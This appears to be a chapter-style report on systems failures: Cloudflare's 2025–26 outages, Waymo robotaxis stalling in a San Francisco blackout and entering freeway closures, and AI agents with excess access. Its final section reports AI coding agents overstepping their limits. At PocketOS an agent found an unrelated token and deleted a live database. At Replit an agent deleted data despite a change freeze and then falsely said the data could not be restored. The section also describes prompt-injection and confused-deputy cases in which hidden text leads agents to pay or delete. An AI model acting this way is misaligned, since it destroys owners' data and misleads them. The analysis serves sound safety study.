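*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, described much of what went wrong in the outage a decade later. It argued that machine-learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, largely because of how they connect to other systems. The paper draws on experience at the company and contains no experiments.

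One of its concepts, the unstable data dependency, fits the Cloudflare case closely. This is an input from another system that changes over time, often because a different team is in charge of it. Even an improvement to the input can do damage. If a model has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated signal, and someone corrects the signal without telling the model's owners, the model will keep compensating for an error that no longer exists. At Cloudflare, the permission change gave users a more complete view of the database, but the query had relied on the incomplete one.

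The paper also warns about undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its operators' knowledge. The operators cannot warn users they don't know about, so any change they make may break something. Cloudflare's query was in a similar position, because it relied on a detail of the database that was not taken into account when the permissions were changed. Strictly, though, the term covers only a model's outputs, and Cloudflare's problem was on the input side.

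A third idea, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that a change to one of a model's inputs can alter the importance of the rest, because the model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others. Changes to the model's learning settings or the selection of its data can have the same effect. This idea explains less of the outage, since the new proxy crashed before the model could score anything. With a higher limit, however, the duplicated features might have reached the model and silently distorted its scores.

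Sculley and colleagues recommend automatic checks of basic facts about a model's configuration, including the number of features it uses. Such a check before the file left the database would have prevented the outage. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of an input until someone has vetted the new version, but the frozen copy goes out of date, which matters a good deal in bot detection.

*Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) later extends the argument to failures in the software that decides which version of a model handles a request, and in the procedures for withdrawing a bad version. Its main claim, that most AI failures begin outside the model, is plausible, but Vardhan gives no figures for it. Tang and colleagues counted failures between systems, but in conventional cloud software.

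Cloudflare's earlier bot models were fixed versions released months or years apart, but the company retrains the current one more often. It warns that scores can shift as a result and advises customers to review their rules periodically. A customer who blocks every request that scores below 30 therefore has an unstable data dependency too, because the same threshold may stop different visitors from one month to the next.

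### The repairs and a second outage

On the day of the November outage, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users. It also promised more "kill switches" for turning features off quickly across the whole network.

Seventeen days later, on 5 December, an existing kill switch triggered another outage. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of the web traffic the company handles, according to Cloudflare (2025). Engineers were protecting customers against a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing program could not handle the new protection, so they used the kill switch to turn off the rule that ran the program. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing so exposed a defect that was many years old. The proxy skipped the rule as intended, then looked for the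 rule's results and failed when there were none. This time the older proxy broke and the new one kept working.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published on 19 December, set out a larger repair programme. Configuration changes would reach the network gradually, as new software already did. The company would also review the "interface contracts" between all its critical products, assuming that each connection will fail at some point. The paper identified two places where better handling of a failure would probably have spared customers in November. When the proxy could not read the new file, it could have used safe default values, and when the bot module failed, it could have given traffic an acceptable score and let it through.

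Both remedies keep websites online but make the failure harder to notice, so bot detection could stay impaired for a long time unless the system also raises an alarm. In its December report, Cloudflare says only that the system will log the error.

### The outage of February 2026

The next failure came from the repair programme. Some customers use their own internet addresses on Cloudflare's network, and Cloudflare announces these addresses to other networks in blocks called prefixes. If it withdraws a prefix, traffic can no longer reach the customer. Staff had been removing prefixes by hand at customers' request, which was risky, so Cloudflare wrote a cleanup job to automate this.

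According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the job was supposed to ask a server for the prefixes awaiting deletion, but its request included the label "pending_delete" without a value. The server ignored the label when its value was empty, so it returned all the prefixes. The job treated every prefix it received as due for deletion and began deleting them.

The job started at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, or 25%. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them within about three and a quarter hours of starting. Many customers could restore their prefixes through the control panel, but about 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers finished restoring those settings at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours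 and seven minutes, but the times in their timeline are five hours and seven minutes apart.

Laravel, a software company, tried to restore its prefixes but found the option locked, and its cloud service was unreachable for about three and a quarter hours (Laravel, 2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* cites a ThousandEyes finding that customers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source of the trouble (Haranas, 2026). Visitors had seen a Cloudflare error page in November, but in February most connections timed out.

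This was almost a pure junction failure. The job and the server each ran as written, but their programmers had different ideas about what an empty value meant. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but not a job acting on its own, and its test data was not realistic enough to expose the mistake. Hochstein (2026) adds in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that cleanup is always dangerous, because it is hard to be completely sure that something is no longer in use. Leaving old material in place also has risks.

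### Fixing one junction at a time

A length check on the feature file would not have prevented the December outage, which involved a kill switch, or the February outage, which involved a cleanup job. All three outages began with work meant to make the network safer, and the February repair created a connection between systems that had not existed in November.

Suppose a company has 200 junctions, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a serious outage. It can expect two such outages a year. Making one junction perfectly safe lowers that figure to 1.99. If all the outages are equally harmful, halving the damage from each one does as much good as making 100 junctions perfectly safe.

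Sculley and colleagues proposed one such measure in 2015, a limit on how many actions an automated system can take before it alerts a person. A cap of 50 withdrawals an hour, for example, would have stopped the cleanup job in under three minutes. Cloudflare promised a similar safeguard after the February outage.

In February, Cloudflare was still building the gradual rollout and fast recovery systems for its address data, so the February incident is not good evidence that such broad measures fail. Hochstein considers these gaps unavoidable, because a company can know about a risk and work on it for months before the solution is ready.

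On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that the repair programme was complete. If a new configuration file is unreadable, the proxy now keeps using the last good one, or lets traffic through if there is none. Company rules ban "unwrap" in almost all code, and AI systems check proposed changes against these rules. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented the November and December outages, but does not say the same about February.

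The ban on "unwrap" would not have helped in February, because the server reported no error and returned a valid list. Another new rule requires programs to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. That rule might have stopped the cleanup job, but only if someone had specified that a list of prefixes awaiting deletion should never include every prefix.

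## Waymo's driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. The cars could cross intersections where the traffic lights were out, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe. The staff did not have the capacity to handle all the requests, just as the servers had run out of capacity in the Microsoft 365 outage.

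### The afternoon of 20 December

The main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later with about 130,000 customers affected, according to PG&E (2025), the utility that owns the substation. CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power* puts the first loss of power that day at about 9:40 a.m. PG&E restored power to most customers within six to eight hours but not to the last 3,800 until early on 23 December, when it was still investigating the root cause.

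The fullest accounts of what the cars did come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. In the first, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. This timeline combines both filings with PG&E's statements.

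| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark traffic signals |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
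| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

After suspending the service, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed rides the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

### Why the cars waited

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also sends a confirmation request to remote staff and waits in place for an answer. The staff advise the car's software by responding to its queries (Insurance Journal, 2025). They usually answer promptly, so the car pauses only briefly.

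In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo says it adopted these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, however, hundreds of cars met dark signals across a large part of the city, crossing more than 7,000 in all. Their requests created a backlog, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo does not explain why the surge came nearly four hours after the main outage began.

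The interface contract between the cars and the staff included an assumption about timing, as Flink's did, but a Waymo car that got no answer stood still instead of repeating its request. Stopping when in doubt is sensible for one car on an ordinary day, but many cars doing so at once can block the streets that they and everyone else need.

The cars can also block each other. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points to images from that day of robotaxis obstructing other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Answering one car's request correctly does not help if another stalled car is in front of it.

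Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo's account largely supports this. But the rule that made a car wait for an answer was also part of the design, and it was safe only while Waymo had enough people to respond.

### A worked example of the queue

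These numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's. Suppose the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, they keep up. At 90, the backlog grows by 30 every minute and reaches 900 after half an hour. A car that sends a request then waits 15 minutes for an answer.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 50 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes an hour and a half to clear. Even if no new requests arrive, clearing it takes 15 minutes.

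Staff would have little warning before requests exceeded their capacity. In a standard queue model, where requests arrive at random and the staff are treated as one very fast worker who can handle 60 requests a minute, the average wait is 5 seconds at 50 requests a minute, 19 seconds at 57 and 59 seconds at 59. Above 60, the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts.

The example exaggerates in one respect, because a waiting car sends no further requests. A fleet of 900 cars, each sending a request after every ten minutes of driving on average, would start at 90 requests a minute. As more cars stopped, the rate would fall until 600 were moving and sending the 60 requests a minute that the staff can answer. The queue would then stop growing, but only because the other 300 cars, a third of the fleet, were standing still, each waiting five minutes.

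Congestion could make this worse, since a car trapped behind a stalled one may need help too. Waymo could reduce the demand for help by taking cars off the road, which it did 55 minutes after the surge began. In the simpler version of the example, deciding to do so after five minutes would have left a backlog of 150 instead of 1,650.

### The people behind the cars

All the cars in a driverless taxi service share one pool of remote support staff, which is easy to overlook because each car seems to have its own helper. A company can staff that pool for an average day if it assumes that cars run into trouble at different times, but a blackout gives many of them the same problem at once.

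Police and firefighters who needed a car moved also had to go through people at Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. At a later public hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had slowed both its remote assistance and its hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The blackout therefore stalled the cars and also slowed the services needed to get them moved.

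The hotline had also worked poorly six months earlier, when there was no large power cut. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls on 8 June 2025, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor. This makes it harder to regard what happened in December as purely a freak event.

The overload spread from Waymo's staff to the city's 911 dispatchers. The 911 service received 3,978 calls that day, 43% more than average. Most had nothing to do with driverless cars, but a dispatcher on hold with Waymo had less time for them.

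### Two readings of the same day

By Waymo's measure, the cars coped well. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the state defines as stops of at least two minutes that a car cannot end without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the rest by hand. Waymo cautions that many of these stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary congestion or erratic drivers. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made about one such stop for every four or five signals crossed. The company told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address.

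City officials considered the cars an obstruction to emergency services. They identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32, firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of the units on its way. A dispatcher who called the hotline about that car at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Stalled Waymo cars also blocked buses and other public transport in seven incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

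Waymo and the city disagree on some details, such as how often first responders moved its cars. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city has records of at least four. But mostly they are measuring different things. Waymo's 96% figure counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one and doesn't account for what was behind the car. The remaining 4% could be as many as 64 stops, and a few stops in the wrong places can do serious harm.

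The city's evidence has gaps as well. Its staff kept records to run emergency services, not to study driverless cars, so the 42 incidents are probably an undercount. SFMTA also concedes that the effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the blackout. Neither side reports an injury caused by a stalled car, but the city does not say what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

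Better data could settle part of the argument. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo claimed that its stoppage figures were confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported its refusal to release them. The company published the totals three weeks later. When the city filed its reply, it still did not have the length and location of each stop, which it would need to compare the stops with ambulance and bus routes.

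### What changed afterwards

Waymo made two technical changes within six weeks. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so managers can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests for confirmation.

Both changes address the queue without adding staff. In the worked example, if marking the region cut requests from 90 a minute to 45, the staff would keep up easily. However, cars would cross more intersections without checking with staff, and the benefit depends on Waymo marking the right area at the right time. If power returns to some streets before others, the marking may be out of date in places.

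The utilities commission questioned Waymo as part of a wider review of the commission's rules for driverless taxis. The city asked the commission to require operators to plan for emergencies, with requirements that grow with fleet size. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, covered in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), members of San Francisco's governing board doubted that Waymo's promises went far enough. Waymo and the city agreed that operators rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

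### Closed freeways, 2026

Waymo's next major difficulty was with road closures. The company began taking passengers onto California freeways in November 2025 and eventually did so in five of its 13 US operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By May 2026, federal records listed 13 cases of its cars driving into closed freeway construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco. Waymo said the Phoenix cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", in a filing quoted in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

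Waymo suspended freeway rides on 19 May and gradually restored them from late July. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the software problem (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

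California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. ABC News reports in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

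During the May suspension, Waymo said that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Thirteen errors are very few by comparison, but the 10,000 figure covers construction zones in general, most of which a car may be allowed to drive through, so it is a poor measure of how often the cars misread a full closure. The November entries are also more worrying than their number alone would make them, because they came after a recall meant to fix the problem.

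### Temporary changes made by others

In the blackout and on the freeways, other organisations had temporarily changed how the road worked. A failure at PG&E turned intersections into four-way stops, road crews closed lanes, and police officers held back traffic. Human drivers learn of such changes from signs, cones, gestures and the behaviour of other drivers. A driverless car has to recognise the same cues or receive the information some other way.

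San Francisco does have one such channel, through which dispatchers tell driverless car companies to avoid an area. They sent two messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. These messages can keep other cars away, but they don't help a car that has already stalled there and is waiting for an answer.

The cars made nearly opposite errors in the blackout and at the freeway closures. In the blackout, they generally recognised the dark signals but sometimes asked for permission that was slow to come. At the closures, they went ahead when they should have stopped. The cause of the November entries remains unclear, and nothing suggests that a shortage of remote staff played a part. Waymo made its cars more decisive after the blackout, but they need to be more hesitant at freeway closures. Making them bolder or more cautious in general would therefore improve one kind of case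 and worsen the other, so they need to know what has changed on a particular road.

Both cases also involved correlated failure. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, which may be why three of them entered one closure. Human drivers misread signs too, but their errors vary more.

### The crash record

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety data show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%.

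An independent comparison also favours the cars, though by a smaller margin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 68% fewer crashes per mile across four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the reduction in that city was 35%, whereas Waymo's figure for injury crashes there is 90%. The two figures are compatible because the IIHS figure includes many minor crashes. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

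This record is a good reason not to judge the cars by two bad episodes alone. It is weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers cover only surface streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

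Crash rates also leave out obstruction, such as a car delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes without hitting anything. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road safety regulator, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Claims Journal reports that his agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

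## A coding agent and a chat agent with too much access, 2025 and 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single request to the company's hosting platform. Eight months earlier, attackers had used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy records from the accounts of hundreds of companies. In both cases, people had already granted the permission that was used, and it covered far more than they had in mind. Waymo's cars, by contrast, stalled because they were waiting for permission.

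### Tokens and their scope

An account owner creates an access token or approves a program's request for one, and the program attaches the token to every request it sends the platform. The platform checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then carries out the request. It generally doesn't check who is holding the token. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, sums up this rule as "possession implies usability".

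A token's scope is what it permits. The paper treats this as a set of pairs, each made up of a resource and an action the holder may take on it. Suppose an account has three projects, each with a test environment and a live one, and each environment has five resources, such as a database and a web domain. If the owner can view, change or delete every resource, a token for the whole account permits 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 90 pairs. A token for one environment permits 15. Someone who only wants to view and change one domain needs only two pairs, but either token would also let them delete a database.

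Excess scope is easy to miss because a token that has it still works, and the owner can go on believing that it permits only what they use it for. Owners find and fix missing scope the first time a program needs it and fails. The difference between what the owner believes the token permits and what the platform allows is a latent defect in the interface contract between them.

### The deletion at PocketOS

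PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data on the hosting platform Railway and used Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging (testing) environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage, with an access token that it went looking for and found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that PocketOS could see.

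The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping its customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two agree on the sequence of events but not on how far customers could limit a token's access. Crane claims customers could not limit it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token covered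 a whole account, the widest scope available. He concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

Each is partly right. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists three types of token that users can create in the dashboard. They differ in how much of an account they cover, but all allow the same actions there. A fourth type, for apps that act on a user's behalf, can have more specific permissions. A company usually changes domains on its live service, so even a token limited to the live environment might have let the agent delete the database there. Some users wanted finer limits. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, another user asked for a read-only token for "peace of mind" when working with AI agents.

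Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Since August 2025, people had been able to restore a volume within 48 hours of deleting it in the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025), which announced this feature, did not mention that deletions through the API were still final. Abdelwahab explains that automated software-release programs rely on the API to carry out their requests. This reliance assumes that a valid request reflects a decision someone has already made. An engineer who writes a deletion into a script has usually thought about it first, but the agent decided in the middle of a task, and nobody reviewed its decision.

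PocketOS had also assumed that its backups would survive if it lost the data. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, though Crane considers the warning buried. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable", and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. PocketOS could not reach the backups or the off-site copies by itself, so the difference between deleted and unavailable backups mattered little during the outage. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, opened by document8n, an apparent member of Railway's staff promised to separate backups from volumes. Railway's *Backups* page still carried the warning in December 2026.

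The agent made the last assumption. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This explanation is plausible but weak evidence, because a language model composes it afterwards and it may not match what led to the deletion. The agent also wrote that it had broken every rule it had, but the rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and did not strictly cover a request to Railway. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had told the agent to delete anything.

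Other agents have used credentials they came across. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, planted an administrator's credential in a database and gave small language models work to do there with limited permissions. In most trials, the models never saw the credential. When they did, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 trials and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. The agents mostly read the credential after the database refused one of their requests, much as PocketOS's agent went looking for a token after a mismatch. The models were far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, so these rates may not apply to it.

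### Recovery and repairs

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of finding the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not say whether it could recover the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact. Most of the disruption therefore seems to have come from waiting rather than the difficulty of the repair. Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all its data back.

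Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with two other deletions, one at Replit and another at DataTalks.Club, where a coding agent removed a live database and its automatic backups in February 2026. In all three cases, a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. At DataTalks.Club, that layer was a copy AWS held internally. But three well-publicised cases cannot show how often agents destroy data permanently.

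A week after the incident, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour grace period to deletions through the API. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. The grace period would not have kept PocketOS online, but it would have let PocketOS reverse the deletion itself instead of waiting two days. It does not help a customer who takes more than 48 hours to notice a deletion.

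Abdelwahab recommends that agents use a newer connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, and claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent limited to a fixed list may still use a permitted tool on the wrong resource.

### Replit's deletion in July 2025

In a similar case, one company, Replit, supplied both the coding agent and the platform. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on overeager coding agents, cites a count of 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it, Fortune (2025) reported, and Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones.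 It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, which needed a stray token to reach live data, Replit's agent already had access because development work and the live site shared a database.

### The Drift thefts

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, a platform that stores customer records. They used OAuth, a common method in which a user approves an app's access to an account on another platform and the platform gives the app a token. Drift therefore stored tokens for many companies.

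Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS. Google believes these credentials were their main aim, so a company's losses could go well beyond its sales records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

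Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. This cut off every connection at once, but the attackers had already copied data. Salesloft had indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. But on 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to get into a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its email and office service. Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

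The thefts reached so many organisations because one supplier held access tokens for all of them. The attackers' requests to Salesforce carried valid tokens, so they did not need to break into each company separately or find a flaw in Salesforce. The companies' failures were correlated, even though the companies may have had nothing in common except the same chat agent.

Storing many companies' tokens with one supplier can make thefts rarer but much larger. For example, if 700 companies each keep their own token, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing it, about seven will lose one in a typical year. If one supplier keeps all 700 tokens and has the same 1% chance of losing them, the average is still seven a year, but most years will have no thefts and about one year in a hundred will have 700. In practice, the supplier's chance is unlikely to be the same, because it can probably afford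 better security than a small company but is also a much more attractive target.

Drift's AI seems to have played no part in the thefts, although CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked them to a "third-party AI agent". Nothing in Google's findings suggests that anyone deceived the chat agent or that it made a bad decision. An ordinary program with the same tokens would have exposed the same companies.

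### Accident and attack

In both cases, a permission granted for a narrow purpose allowed much more than that purpose required. Drift presumably needed to look up and update records as it chatted with a company's customers, but its tokens also let whoever held them export data in bulk.

| | PocketOS | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the permission | Adding and removing web domains | Connecting a chat agent to customer records |
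| Who misused it | The customer's own coding agent | Attackers with stolen tokens |
| Harm | Deletion | Disclosure |
| Organisations affected | One company and its customers | Potentially more than 700 |
| Remedy | Railway restored the data | Revoking tokens stopped further access only |

Deletion is easier to repair than disclosure, because a platform can build in an undo period for deletions but cannot take back a password that a thief has already seen. Deletion is also hard to overlook, while copying leaves the original data in place and can go unnoticed for days.

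In October, six months after the PocketOS deletion, Railway had its own breach. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker obtained a credential that was meant only for building customers' software but that another internal system also trusted. The attacker obtained secrets from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. Unauthorised use of AI services with stolen keys came to about $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Railway had misjudged what the credential gave access to, the same mistake a customer had made in April.

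*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of incidents in which AI agents caused harm or served an attacker's goal. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. Public reports are a poor guide to how often accidents or attacks happen, though, and may omit near misses.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a company where developers had turned off the approval step for their coding agents' commands. Two of the agents deleted tables from live databases. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to discard them, so the company did not count the deletions as incidents. The same access could have destroyed customers' data.

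### The confused deputy problem

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a related failure, now known as the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its own authority to do something that person isn't allowed to do. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging output. When a user chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, although the user had no right to touch it.

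*Proof-of-Continuity*, which retells Hardy's example, defines the problem by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Each permission in the example made sense separately, because the compiler had to write to the directory and users had to be able to name their output. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) attributes the error to confusing the authority to act with the choice of what to act on. If users had needed to supply their own right to write to a file along with its name, the request would have failed.

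AI agents can easily become confused deputies. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, provides the list. The request need not come from the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is asked to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the second agent pays. The payment service can confirm that the credential is valid but not that the user wanted the payment.

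Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Kaya and colleagues tested this with a customer-support note that contained a hidden instruction to delete data. Agents with restricted permissions could still delete individual records. On four of the database systems, between a third and a little over half of the original records lost under those restrictions were deleted because agents obeyed the note.

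Neither main case meets the strict definition of a confused deputy. PocketOS had the right to delete its own volume, and the agent was working for PocketOS, so nobody borrowed authority they lacked. The Drift attackers used the tokens directly instead of persuading the chat agent to act for them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of security in multi-agent systems, lists token theft and overly broad scope as separate threats from the confused deputy. The distinction matters because checking whether the user has the right to do what they ask would have protected Hardy's billing file but would not have stopped PocketOS's agent. Still, in all three cases, the system could check that a permission existed but not what it was for.

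### Who was to blame

The model can be faulted for taking a drastic step that nobody had requested, based on a guess. Crane puts more of the blame on Cursor and Railway. PocketOS was already using what Crane considered the best model on the market, with explicit safety rules, so it could not have bought a better one.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on this question, having rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. For Replit, the hazard was a set of software tests that ran on the live database, and the control's tests used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 without it. The full set of 108 replications tested agents built on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, the agents caused the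 reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

These results show that the surroundings matter a great deal, but the models may still be partly at fault. Each model avoided the harm in at least two-thirds of the runs with the hazard, so a more careful one might have avoided it in the rest. In another test, the researchers followed each tool's output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. Harm fell to 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but stayed between 83% and 98% with a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard. This suggests that the models often fail to notice a danger rather than ignore it, so whoever knew about the danger and could have pointed it out bears some responsibility.

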